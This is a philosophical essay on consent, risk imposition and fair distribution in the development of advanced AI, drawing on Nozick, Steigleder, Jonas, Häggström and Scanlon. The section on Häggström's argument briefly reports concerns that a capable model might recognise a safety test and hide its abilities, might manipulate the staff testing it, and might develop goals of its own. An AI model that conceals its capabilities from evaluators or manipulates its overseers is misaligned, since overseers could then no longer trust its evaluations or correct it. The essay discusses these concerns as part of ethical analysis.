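# Consent and distributive justice in the development of fast-moving transformative technology

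## What consent and fair distribution mean when a technology affects everyone

Consent and distributive justice are two standards for judging whether one party may expose others to danger in pursuit of some gain. Consent concerns whether the people at risk agreed, and distributive justice concerns how benefits, burdens and risks should be divided among people. Philosophers developed both standards mainly for settled relationships, such as those between a surgeon and a patient or a state and its citizens, and a technology that affects everyone fits neither pattern well. If the directors of a few organisations decide to build a very powerful AI system, billions of people who had no part in the decision then live with the chance that they will lose their work, their safety or, on the gravest forecasts, their lives. The question is whether the directors may go ahead, and on what terms.

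To impose a risk is to expose someone to a chance of harm through one's own action, whether or not the harm occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes throwing a brick from a high building at a passer-by, which is meant to harm, from throwing it without checking whether anybody is below, which imposes a risk even if the pavement is empty. Risk analysts usually define "risk" more narrowly, as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity, often measured in expected deaths. That figure is the same whether the people in danger chose the risk, accepted it or never heard of it. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, treats the difference between chosen and imposed risk as central. People mostly choose their own risk from saturated fat, while others tend to impose the risk from a liquefied natural gas plant on them, so she finds more to dispute in the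 second case.

### The kinds of consent

Medicine has the most demanding account of consent. Under the doctrine described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a physician must disclose the risks and alternatives, and a competent patient must understand them and agree voluntarily. The patient may refuse even when every expert thinks she is wrong. For example, doctors may not force a transfusion on a competent Jehovah's Witness who rejects blood on religious grounds. A volunteer in a medical study may leave at any point.

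Courts have disagreed about what doctors must disclose before a patient consents. Some have required what doctors conventionally mention, others what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others what the particular patient would want to know given her own values. Consent also requires understanding, which is often missing. Many volunteers overrate a trial's benefits because they believe it exists to treat them, when its purpose is to gather knowledge. Consent must also be voluntary, which rules out coercion. Roughly, coercion means getting someone to agree by threatening to leave her much worse off than she is now, or than she is entitled to be, if she refuses. Philosophers still dispute whether a poor man agrees voluntarily when nobody threatens him but he can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial.

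According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent, the case for a demanding consent procedure is stronger when an intervention is more dangerous, has more impact or is more morally controversial, and when the practitioner has conflicting interests and little supervision. By those criteria, a technology with some chance of causing a catastrophe should require a great deal of consent. But the case for requiring each person's consent is weaker when a decision affects a very large number of people. Governments change traffic rules, with large effects on how many people die on the roads, and hardly anyone thinks that each citizen must consent first.

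Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, sets aside the number of people affected and still finds that the medical model of consent transfers badly to technology. A patient who reaches the consent form has usually accepted the aim, which is to get well. People who live near a new installation may reject the aim, as did opponents of third-generation mobile antennas, who saw them only as a luxury. Engineers also disagree more about the size of a risk than doctors do, because their estimates rest on assumptions about how people will use a device and in what surroundings. Asveld concludes that technology calls for wider public debate than medicine does, including debate about aims, but that the individual's judgement should be less decisive. The first conclusion seems stronger than the second. Asveld acknowledges that she takes existing practice as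 given, and uncertainty about the size of a risk does not obviously justify giving the people who bear it less of a say.

Since it is impossible to ask everyone for explicit consent, defenders of large projects look for substitutes. One is tacit consent, which people give by their conduct, as when a patient sees the needle and holds out her arm. The gesture counts because convention gives it that meaning and because she could have withdrawn her arm. Staying where one is does not count in the same way. Some eighteenth-century writers held that subjects consent to their king's rule by not emigrating. In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume replied that a man carried aboard a ship asleep does not freely accept the captain's rule by remaining, because he can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Someone who goes on living in a society that a new technology has transformed consents to the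 change about as freely as the man on the ship consents to the captain's rule.

Hypothetical consent is the claim that people would agree if someone asked them and they reasoned well. For example, a doctor gives blood to an unconscious woman because she would surely have said yes. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) sets out two objections. The first is that consent is a power, and a power that nobody has exercised changes nothing, just as a runner earns no medal for a race she would have won. The second is that the imagined consent seems to add nothing to the justification, because the woman would have agreed out of a wish to live, and that wish already looks like reason enough for the transfusion.

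Enoch thinks hypothetical consent partly survives these objections. It can answer the concern he calls nonalienation, that what happens to a person should fit her own deep commitments, but not the concern for sovereignty, that she should have the final word. Stark finds a similar limit in *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy*. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Stark grants that it may bind nobody, but she argues that it can still show a rule to be legitimate, because it shows that people have reason to accept it. Her example is the card game Hearts, where a player who never agreed to a ban on hearts in the first trick has no duty to observe it, though the ban may be reasonable. The result depends largely on how one describes the imagined players, since some want a game of skill and others prefer luck. The same problem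 arises with a gamble on behalf of humanity, where people's deep commitments differ far more than card players' do.

Proxy consent is permission that one person gives on another's behalf, as when a parent agrees to a small child's operation. Proxies can misread the other person's wishes or follow their own interests, and nobody has an obvious claim to act as proxy for people not yet born.

Collective authorisation is permission that a group gives through a shared procedure and that binds the members who disagree. If a town votes to admit a chemical works, for example, the households next to the site must accept it even if they voted against it. The difficulty is determining who belongs to the group and who may decide for it. Hume observed that even in the English Revolution of 1688, which his contemporaries admired as government by consent, a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly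 ten million. He estimated that in Athens, counting women, slaves and foreigners, less than a tenth of those who had to obey the laws had ever voted for them. When one country votes on a technology with worldwide effects, people elsewhere are likewise affected without having a vote. Collective authorisation also requires an actual decision procedure, so an opinion survey cannot provide it.

Behind all the substitutes lies a practical worry, that a demand for everyone's actual agreement would give each person a veto over everyone else.

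### Tests of a fair distribution

Consent doesn't guarantee a fair division of gains and losses, and a planner can impose a fair one without it. The division therefore needs its own standards, and a small example is enough to show how the main ones differ.

A hypothetical project raises the well-being of 100 people from 50 units each to 60 and lowers that of 100 poorer people from 20 units each to 16. The example assumes that the winners can transfer units to the losers without waste, which is optimistic because real transfers waste some.

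The total-benefit test sums everyone's gains and losses. The winners gain 1,000 units and the losers lose 400, so the project produces a net gain of 600. A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The project is not a Pareto improvement because it leaves 100 people worse off, and hardly any large technological change would be one.

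The Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is looser. A project passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay anything. This project passes because the winners could pay the losers 400 units and keep 600.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is, and they can reach different verdicts on this project depending on how much more. The project fails if a unit counts more than 2.5 times as much for the poorer group as for the richer one, because 400 × 2.5 = 1,000. Formally, a prioritarian adds up *f*(*w*) across people, where *w* is a person's well-being and *f* is a function that rises ever more slowly. If *f* is the square root, the sum for one richer and one poorer person rises from about 11.54 to 11.75, and the project passes. If *f* is the natural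 logarithm, the sum falls from about 6.91 to 6.87, and the project fails.

Egalitarians care about the gap between people, which widens from 30 units to 44. Most of them also value things other than equality, so they would see this as a serious objection to the project, though perhaps not a decisive one.

The verdicts change once the winners actually pay.

| Test | No payment (60 and 16) | Each winner pays 4 (56 and 20) | Each winner pays 7 (53 and 23) |
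|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Pareto improvement | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Kaldor-Hicks | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Prioritarianism | Depends on the weight | Passes | Passes |
| Equality | Fails: gap of 44 | Fails: gap of 36 | Neutral: gap stays at 30 |

Suppose a technology makes a richer group 10 units better off and a poorer group 4 units worse off. If the richer group pays the poorer group 4 units, the poorer group is back where it began and the richer group keeps the whole surplus. A payment of 7 splits the surplus evenly, leaving each group 3 units better off. A promise to "compensate the losers" could mean either payment. Judging these outcomes only by how they distribute the gains ignores whether anyone asked the poorer group.

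John Harsanyi and John Rawls both tried to use hypothetical consent as a test of distribution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk recounts, Harsanyi imagined people choosing a social order without knowing their own place in it, each with a chance of landing in any position equal to that position's share of the population. They would choose the order with the highest expected utility. Rawls supposed that people didn't know the probabilities either, and concluded that they would choose the order whose worst position is as good as possible. Both were concerned with whole societies, but their reasoning also applies to the example. Harsanyi's choosers would accept an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 4 because the average gain is 3, while Rawls's would refuse because the worst position falls from 20 to 16. The entry is sceptical that the device helps with actual risks,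 and the example supports that doubt because the poorer hundred already know which group they are in.

### Prospects, outcomes and people not yet born

Suppose instead that 200 equally well-off people actually draw lots for the two positions. The project is good for everyone ex ante, meaning judged by each person's prospects before the draw, because each can expect to gain 3 units. But 100 people still end up worse off, so the project has losers when judged ex post, by its actual results.

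Judging a risky decision only by its outcome or only by its prospects is unsatisfactory. Suppose engineers leave a bridge unreinforced when it has an even chance of collapsing under one heavy load, and it happens to hold. Calling their decision right because nothing went wrong offends common sense, which favours looking at prospects. But looking only at prospects can obscure the losses people end up suffering. Suppose the choice is between exposing one person to a 90 per cent chance of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a 1 per cent chance. Expected deaths are 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so anyone who simply minimises expected deaths must expose the single person. Many people find that unfair, which is easy to understand ex ante because no one in the larger group faces more than a small risk. Yet if those hundred risks are independent, there is about a 63 per cent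 chance that at least one person will die, and whoever dies loses everything, however good her odds were. Some technological risks are not independent. If a single failure would kill everyone, each person's small risk of death is also a small risk that nobody will be left to compensate.

Another question is whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that matter are those on people who exist or who will exist whatever is chosen. Human extinction would then be terrible for the people it killed, but the absence of later generations would add nothing to the loss. Philosophers who reject the view often regard those missing generations as the larger part of the loss. The view also has an awkward consequence if humanity survives. Big social changes affect who meets whom, and so who is born. If a policy leaves the world poorer in 150 years but also changes who is alive then,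 those people cannot complain that they would have been better off without it, because they would not have existed. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and it makes harm to distant generations hard to describe as a wrong to anyone in particular.

### Why speed matters

When a technology spreads slowly, there is time to correct mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk describes how engineers tested car air bags on dummies of many sizes before their mass introduction around 1990. The air bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly lightly, and engineers then made them much safer by studying real accidents. If a technology reaches everyone before engineers can learn from the first injuries, the whole population takes part in the trial.

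Rapid development weakens consent in several ways. Bioethicists generally accept that a patient can consent to a treatment with undiscovered side effects, but that patient knows about the treatment and can refuse it. People who learn of a technology only after its release had no chance to refuse it. Research volunteers also have the right to leave a study, and people cannot easily exercise a similar right if a technology has spread too far for anyone to withdraw it.

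Adaptation and compensation take time as well. A worker whose trade declines over thirty years may be able to retire, while one whose trade disappears in three years has to find another in mid-career. Before the winners in the example can pay their 4 units, someone must identify the losers, measure what they lost, pass a law and raise the money. If the losses come first, compensation is still only a possibility, and the winners may meanwhile gain enough influence to resist paying.

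Lack of time can also excuse acting without consent. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient, for example, because waiting would endanger her. A developer who hurries because a competitor is close behind has a weaker claim to this exception, because he helped create the emergency and the people at risk are able to give or refuse consent. His claim is stronger if he hurries because the technology might cure an illness, since he did not cause the illness, but he could still ask the patients for their consent.

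AI makes the problem of timing acute. Developers release new systems several times a year, and these can reach users in many countries within days. But legislatures often need years to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it.

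## The view that no one may risk everyone's life without permission

The strictest view is that nobody may put other people's lives at risk without their consent. Under this view, developers of a technology that might kill everyone must get everyone's permission or stop. The view rests on a common conviction that only the person herself may decide to risk her life. Its defenders must still explain why many ordinary risks, such as those drivers pose to pedestrians, seem to need no permission.

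### Rights against risk

Nearly everyone accepts a right not to be killed, but it is less clear whether people also have a right not to be exposed to a small chance of being killed. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a defence of strong individual rights, Nozick (1974) asked how small the probability of a harm can be before imposing it no longer violates someone's rights. One proposal is to limit expected harm, meaning probability times severity. This fails if stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, as the natural-rights tradition holds. If the limit is a penny and a death counts as a loss of ten million dollars, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone already reaches it, which would rule out nearly all ordinary activities, such as boiling a kettle. A higher limit would look arbitrary. Nozick found no principled place to draw the line. He suggested in a note that a better theory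 might classify risky acts by something other than probability, but he knew of no satisfactory theory of that kind.

Nozick also asked whether people might impose risks freely as long as they pay for the damage. For some injuries no payment is enough, so a rule of "act and compensate" amounts to a ban in those cases. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to compensate.

A prior question is why imposing a risk wrongs anyone if no harm results. Steigleder, a German philosopher, answers with an example in *Risk and Rights* (2012). A man picks up a pistol that may or may not be loaded, aims it at his companion and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, so as it turned out nobody was in danger, but the man plainly should not have pulled the trigger, because he had to allow for the possibility that it was loaded. Philosophers disagree about whether exposure to risk is itself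 a harm. Claire Finkelstein says it is, while Stephen Perry originally held that a risk only expresses our ignorance of who will be hurt. Steigleder thinks the right not to be exposed to such risks holds either way, because it depends on what a reasonable person would have assumed beforehand.

He accepts that people may sometimes impose risks. Like Samuel Scheffler and Christopher Schroeder, whom he cites, he holds that an unqualified right against risk would drastically restrict everyone's freedom. He recognizes both a right not to be exposed to serious risks without sufficient reason and a limited right to act in ways that endanger others. When the two conflict, he still starts from prohibition, because the person acting has a choice and the people exposed do not.

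Some risks are generally permissible on this account because banning them would restrict people's freedom too much. Someone with a heavy cold may go to work in many circumstances, since the illness she might pass on is short and fairly mild. People may drive, although cars kill, because an attentive driver who follows the rules can control the danger. Steigleder generally prohibits most other risks, including uncontrolled risks of serious harm, risks of harm that no payment can compensate for, and risks that may seem controllable but would harm a great many people at once. A technology that might kill everyone belongs in the last group even if its makers are confident that they can control it.

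He allows three justifications for imposing such a risk:

- **Consent.** The people exposed may accept the risk by giving direct, informed consent. No developer of advanced AI has this from the public.
- **Emergency.** A good chance of saving lives may justify a smaller risk to others in a particular crisis. Steigleder excludes practices that permanently endanger some people in order to help others, which rules out a continuing programme of development.
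- **Prevention of greater risks.** A society may accept a dangerous practice if it prevents greater dangers that nobody can prevent more safely. Everyone exposed must be better protected overall, and the community must support those who are harmed.

Only the third gives a developer much room to argue. The developer would have to show that people face a greater danger without advanced AI, and that no safer means would deal with it. Even then, the developer could not meet the support condition, at least in the case of extinction, because no community would remain to provide support.

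### Jonas's principle

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas reached a stricter conclusion by a different argument. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he argued that earlier moral codes dealt with acts whose effects stayed close to the person acting, but that modern technology has effects across the planet and far into the future. He proposed a new imperative, one version of which reads: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He later wrote in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that neither the existence nor the essence of humanity as a whole may ever be "made a stake in the hazards of action" (quoted in a review in the Claremont Review of Books).

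His first reason is that people's power to act has outgrown their ability to predict the effects. People once had little reason to study remote effects, because they could do little at a distance. They now have a duty to know those effects and often cannot. Jonas concluded that ignorance of the ultimate consequences is itself a reason for restraint. He also stressed that technological effects are often irreversible and build on one another, so that past experience is no guide to each new step. People not yet born have no vote or lobby, and those responsible will be dead by the time they can complain.

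These reasons support great caution, but not yet an absolute prohibition. Jonas based the prohibition on the idea that human existence is the precondition of every obligation and so cannot be traded against other goods. He admitted that this was hard to prove. Kant had tested a rule by asking whether everyone could follow it without contradiction, and Jonas saw no contradiction in the present generation securing its own happiness through the non-existence of later ones. He concluded that the duty to ensure humanity continues must have a metaphysical basis, but near the end of the essay he admitted that he could not provide one, because modern science had eroded the grounds for doing so.

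Jonas's principle that humanity may never be a stake in a gamble does not depend on permission. It would forbid the gamble even if everyone alive voted for it, whereas a defender of consent would have to say that a unanimous vote might authorise it. The difference is small in practice, because infants and the unborn cannot consent.

### Häggström's argument about AI

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) applies the demand for permission to AI companies. He begins with an example in which you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, and any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car.

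Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. The cases differ in three ways. First, the risk in the story is fixed at 1 per cent, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. Second, the possible benefits and losses are both vastly greater in the AI case. Third, the driver asks for permission and Altman does not. Häggström thinks that all three differences strengthen Altman's obligation to hold back. The third clearly does, but it is doubtful that the second does, because a large benefit can justify a risk that saving five minutes cannot.

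He then looks for a tolerable level of risk. He would not object if the driver proposed a manoeuvre that had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing the passengers. He suspects that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. This is also a problem for Jonas, because his "never", read literally, would forbid people to cross the street.

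A one-in-a-million risk is harder to dismiss. If a release has that chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Counting future people raises the figure to 10 billion, using Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future humans on Earth. Häggström prefers to leave future people out, because the risk to people now alive is reason enough for concern. He also does not treat the figure of 8,000 as decisive, since decision theorists still disagree about how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

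His caution is justified. Road traffic kills far more than 8,000 people a year and few people want to ban it, so expected deaths alone cannot explain why the gamble with AI would be wrong. The two cases differ in whether anyone controls the danger, whether a society can recover, and whether the people exposed had any say, and the explanation has to come from these differences.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has given a much higher limit. As Häggström reports, he proposed in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction that she would accept in return for continuing to develop AI. He put his own at 2 per cent, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers that could destroy it anyway. In a population of 8 billion, a 2 per cent risk of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström says only that his own limit is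 far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. The name "Faust parameter" obscures the problem of consent, because Faust bargained with his own soul. Aaronson's willingness to accept a 2 per cent risk gives him no authority to accept it for anyone else.

Häggström warns against applying such a number to one release at a time. If 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 as well, and for each new model from every other company. If each release carries a risk *p*, the probability of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2 per cent, that probability is about 50.3 per cent after 34 releases and 49.3 per cent after 35.

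| Risk per release | Survival after 10 releases | After 35 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 70% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

For the total risk over 35 releases to stay at 2 per cent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent, or roughly 1 in 1,700.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, so that surviving one release does not change the odds at the next, but they may not be. Perhaps a single unknown fact, such as whether current training methods produce systems that remain obedient as they grow more capable, settles the outcome for every model. In that extreme case the total risk would stay at 2 per cent however many models the companies released. But later models are more capable and may be more dangerous. If the risk began at 2 per cent and rose by a tenth of its value with each release, the chance of survival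 would fall below one half after only 16 releases. Aaronson's own figure was for AI development as a whole, so the warning applies only to companies that would accept the same risk at each release.

Nozick had noticed a similar problem, in which many people each perform an act too safe to worry anyone, but the acts together create a serious danger for which no one person is responsible. He concluded that deciding which acts to allow seems to require some central authority, which individuals with rights but no government would lack. Competing AI companies are in much the same position, because each can honestly regard its next release as a small addition to the total danger.

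Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers and argues that their safety tests cannot meet it. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter. A capable model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. And the staff who run the tests must use the model before anyone knows whether it is safe, which is dangerous if it is good at manipulating people. If he is right, nobody can yet show that developers have the danger under control the way a careful driver does. His argument is strongest against claims of near-certain safety. Imperfect tests can still detect some dangerous models, and a developer who runs them takes less risk than one who runs none.

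OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month that Häggström wrote, and no such catastrophe followed. As in the pistol story, the safe outcome does not show that the decision was right. It is also only weak evidence about the size of the risk. If each release carried a 2 per cent chance of disaster, a run of 34 safe releases would still happen about half the time.

### The Trinity test

Häggström points to a precedent for risking everything on the planet. Before the first test of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Enough heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and if each reaction set off others, the fire would spread around the world. Three physicists compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. They found that the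 losses would be greater, so the reaction should die out.

Emil Konopinski and his two co-authors nevertheless ended their report by writing that the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experiments made further work "highly desirable". The project's leaders went ahead with the Trinity detonation in July 1945. The atmosphere did not ignite, and physicists now know that it could not have, but Häggström argues that those in charge did not know this at the time. However, the report he quotes is dated 1946, a year after the test, so its last sentence can't show exactly what doubts the decision-makers knew about.

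A few officials and scientists made the decision within a secret military project. Nobody outside it could consent or object, including the people in neutral countries who would have burned with everyone else. Even if the emergency of the war excused the secrecy, the people put at risk had not given their permission.

Häggström sees the pattern again in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, the company found that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and said that the risks needed further research. The similar wording proves little, since scientists routinely call for further research. More important, the physicists had stronger grounds for going ahead in 1945, because they could work from known reaction rates towards a physical limit that held for any bomb, while OpenAI had tests of one model and no comparable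 theory of what such systems can do.

### The veto objection

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, argued in 2006 that informed consent works for individuals but not for large groups. As Häggström presents the objection, giving every affected person a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, and would stop the technological progress that has created so much wealth. Without a veto, people cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it would then be wrong to speak of informed consent. In practice, nobody can list exactly whom a new power station will affect, and people who may only accept or refuse a finished plan have no part in working out the alternatives.

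Häggström accepts the objection and asks for democratic approval instead. This is a much weaker requirement than his taxi story suggests. If two of the three passengers voted to jump the bridge, the driver still ought not to do it with the third in the car. Defenders of the stricter view need a way to require everyone's permission for a few terrible risks but not for every factory and road.

#### Thresholds

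The view could require permission only for risks above a certain probability. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, tests this idea with a version of Russian roulette. Someone puts one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing him is 1 in 600,000, so a threshold of 1 in 500,000 would allow it. Yet no amount of enjoyment could justify the act, and a bystander could rightly use force to stop it. Thresholds also favour risks that are spread across many people. A polluter who exposes one neighbour to a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm may exceed the threshold, while one who exposes a million people downstream to a 1-in-a-million chance each does not, even though the second will probably harm somebody.

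The philosopher David McCarthy responds by dropping the threshold. He argues that every imposed risk infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can outweigh the infringement. Smith objects that this makes rights very weak. Using a toaster carries a minute risk of a fire that kills a neighbour, and on this view a wish for toast could be enough to outweigh the neighbour's right.

Smith proposes the kind of theory that Nozick lacked, one that sorts risks by something other than probability. He asks how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. If a toaster kills the man next door, people will want an explanation, such as faulty wiring or a missing alarm. If a game of Russian roulette kills someone, no such explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and this one was as normal as any other. On this account, people have a right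 against risks whose harm would be fairly normal, however improbable it is.

Applied to AI, Smith's test shifts the dispute from a probability that nobody can measure to how a disaster would come about. Häggström believes that a sufficiently capable system may well develop goals of its own unless its makers succeed in preventing it. If that is true, a catastrophe would need little special explanation, and releasing such a system would resemble firing one of the revolvers. Someone who thinks a disaster would require a long series of unrelated failures will see the release as closer to the toaster case. The test doesn't settle which view is right. It also leaves out the number of revolvers, though the difference between ten and ten million surely matters to the sleeping man. Smith accepts this and keeps probability as a second, equally legitimate measure of risk.

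#### Reciprocal risks

Another way to answer Hansson is to exempt the ordinary risks that people impose on one another. The legal scholar Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to a common pool of normal risks, in which each person may impose a usual level of risk on others and accepts the same from them. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) turned a related idea into a test of legal liability, which compares how much risk the two parties to a lawsuit impose on each other.

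The exemption largely explains why drivers don't need each pedestrian's permission, but it doesn't cover every case well. Nozick pointed out that a child killed by such a risk has gained nothing comparable from the sharing of risks. Steigleder adds that many pedestrians and cyclists never drive, so they bear the danger of cars without imposing it on anyone. He prefers to justify driving by the driver's control over the danger.

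Even if the exemption is justified for driving, it doesn't cover a technology that might kill everyone. A few thousand people at AI companies may impose that risk on 8 billion others, who impose nothing similar in return. The developers would die too, as the taxi driver would, but sharing a risk with the people they endanger doesn't make it reciprocal.

#### Irreversible risks to everyone

The most promising reply limits the demand for permission to acts that might kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Hansson's objection is then much weaker. Power stations, vaccines and roads could go ahead under the usual rules, and the demand for permission would apply to very few projects in history, perhaps only the Trinity test and advanced AI. There are good reasons to treat these cases differently, since nobody could compensate the victims, learn from the mistake or try again. Steigleder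 likewise holds that it may be better to use too much force than too little to prevent catastrophic risks, unless the preventive measures themselves threaten a catastrophe.

The rule must still exempt very small risks, or it would forbid crossing the street. Steigleder counts only realistic possibilities as risks, and Smith's test would help to separate a serious danger from a freak accident. A greater difficulty is that someone among 8 billion people will always refuse. Giving everyone a veto over gambles with extinction therefore bans them in practice, and supporters of the veto should defend it as a ban. They can use Jonas's grounds or argue that nobody has the standing to make such a gamble for others. However, the veto would also let a single objector block a project that would make everyone safer.

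### Whether inaction also imposes risk

In the blog post *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that everyone now alive will die anyway unless advanced AI prevents it, so extinction would only change when they die. He calls people who object to imposing risks hypocrites, since they drive to work and spread influenza. He also says that once they start arguing about how large a risk is acceptable, they have conceded that only consequences matter.

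The charge of hypocrisy fails because Steigleder and Smith both offer reasons why driving may be permissible while a gamble with everyone's life is not, and neither reason is simply that the total consequences are better. A defender of rights can also consider the size of a risk without believing that nothing else matters, just as a judge in an assault case can consider how hard someone struck a blow without thinking that only force matters.

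It is also odd to say that people who decline to build a technology impose old age on everyone else. They do not cause ageing, which would happen even if there had never been any AI developers. A duty to rescue might still require them to help. Steigleder's theory includes duties to assist as well as duties not to harm, but he does not allow deliberately sacrificing one person for others. It would be strange if a duty to help some people gave a developer the right to risk everyone's life.

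Aaronson's reason for accepting 2 per cent is harder to answer because it compares one danger to humanity with another. Suppose other causes have a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity. If AI adds a separate 2 per cent risk, building it improves the odds of survival only if it cuts the other dangers to below about 3 per cent. If the risk from AI is 20 per cent, which is closer to Häggström's estimate, the other dangers would have to exceed 20 per cent for building it to improve those odds, even if AI removed them entirely. A developer who relies on this argument owes the public estimates of the risk from AI, the risk from other causes, and how much AI would reduce the latter. The developer must also meet Steigleder's condition by showing that nobody could reduce the other dangers in a safer way.

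Even a favourable comparison would not amount to permission. If the passenger in the taxi were ill and the hospital were across the canal, jumping it might be a sensible risk, but the driver would still have to ask her.

Stopping other people from building a technology is different from declining to build it. A government ban restricts developers and may deprive other people of benefits they would have had. Nozick considered the claim that those whom a ban makes safer should compensate those it disadvantages, such as an epileptic who is not allowed to drive and has to pay for taxis. He thought the claim too broad. Residents near a factory owe its owner nothing for preventing him from using a very risky process, however profitable it would have been. An AI company that has to stop is in much the same position as the factory owner, but a patient waiting for a cure the company might have found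 is not, because she never proposed to endanger anyone.

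## The view that each person must get a fair exchange

Since no gamble could get the permission of 8 billion people, some philosophers stop requiring actual permission and ask whether the person taking the risk could justify it to each person exposed. On this view, someone who never agreed to a risk may still have no good complaint about it if she gets enough in return. This requirement is stricter than the total-benefit test, because large gains to other people do not by themselves justify the risk to her.

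### Scanlon's test

The best-known theory of this kind is the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. He holds that an act is wrong if someone it affects could reasonably reject the principle that allows it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) explains that people can reasonably object only to what a principle does to someone in their own position, and that they cannot add their complaints together. They also cannot reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

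Suppose that killing Bob would spare ten million people some slight discomfort. Bob would die under a principle that allows the killing, which is far worse than what any of the others would suffer under a principle that forbids it. Bob has the strongest individual complaint, so the killing is wrong, and it would still be wrong if it spared ten billion people the same discomfort.

The test concerns the reasons people have, so a spiteful or careless refusal does not count, and nobody gets a veto. But this also makes it a form of hypothetical consent, so people's actual choices don't settle the matter.

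Bob's death is certain, whereas most acts only make a harm more or less likely. Contractualists must therefore decide whether a person's complaint depends on her prospects beforehand or on the harm she actually suffers. The legal scholar Barbara Fried doubts that either answer can work. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015), she argues that many contractualist principles add up harms without calling it that, and that the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct.

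### Frick's vaccines

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante answer, on which complaints depend on prospects. In Frick's main example, as Rüger (2018) recounts it in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What happens to the children | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs | 0 |
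| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and an independent 0.1% chance of dying | 1,000 |
| 3 | 999,000 survive unharmed, but the vaccine fails in 1,000 children whom doctors can already name from their genes | 1,000 |

Rüger supposes that full health is worth 10 units to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. A child can then expect 8 units from Vaccine 1 and 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 from Vaccine 2. Every parent would choose Vaccine 2 if she cared only about her own child, so Frick would choose it for all the children. We could tell every family, including those whose child died, that we had done what was best for their child given what anyone knew. We could not say this to the families of the thousand children whom Vaccine 3 is certain to fail, so Frick prefers Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3.

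The ex post test gives a different result because it is based on the harm that someone will actually suffer. The chance that all million children survive Vaccine 2 is 0.999 to the power of a million, which is less than 10⁻⁴³⁴. Some child will almost certainly die, and her complaint is much stronger than that of a child with a paralysed leg. Under this test we must therefore choose Vaccine 1 and leave a million children disabled, although every parent would have preferred Vaccine 2. Scanlon originally supported the ex post test but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

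However, the ex ante test is very permissive. On these figures, Vaccine 2 would be the better choice for each child as long as her chance of dying was below 20 per cent. At 19 per cent, Vaccine 2 would pass the test even though about 190,000 children would die. Giving death a greater weight would lower the limit, but a risk below the new limit would still lead to many deaths in a large enough population.

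### Victims nobody can name

Rüger objects that the ex ante test depends too much on whether anyone knows who the victims are. He imagines that doctors have identified exactly a thousand children in whom a vaccine will fail, but a computer fault has destroyed the list of names. As far as anyone knows, each child again has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving, so the vaccine passes the test. If the list had survived, the vaccine would not have passed. Yet losing the list does not seem to make it permissible to let the same thousand children die.

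Frick accepts a similar result when doctors could identify the victims only with a very expensive test. He allows us to go ahead without the test if it costs more than we can justifiably be required to spend. Whether we may go ahead then depends heavily on that limit, and an official who favours the risky vaccine has a reason not to look for its victims.

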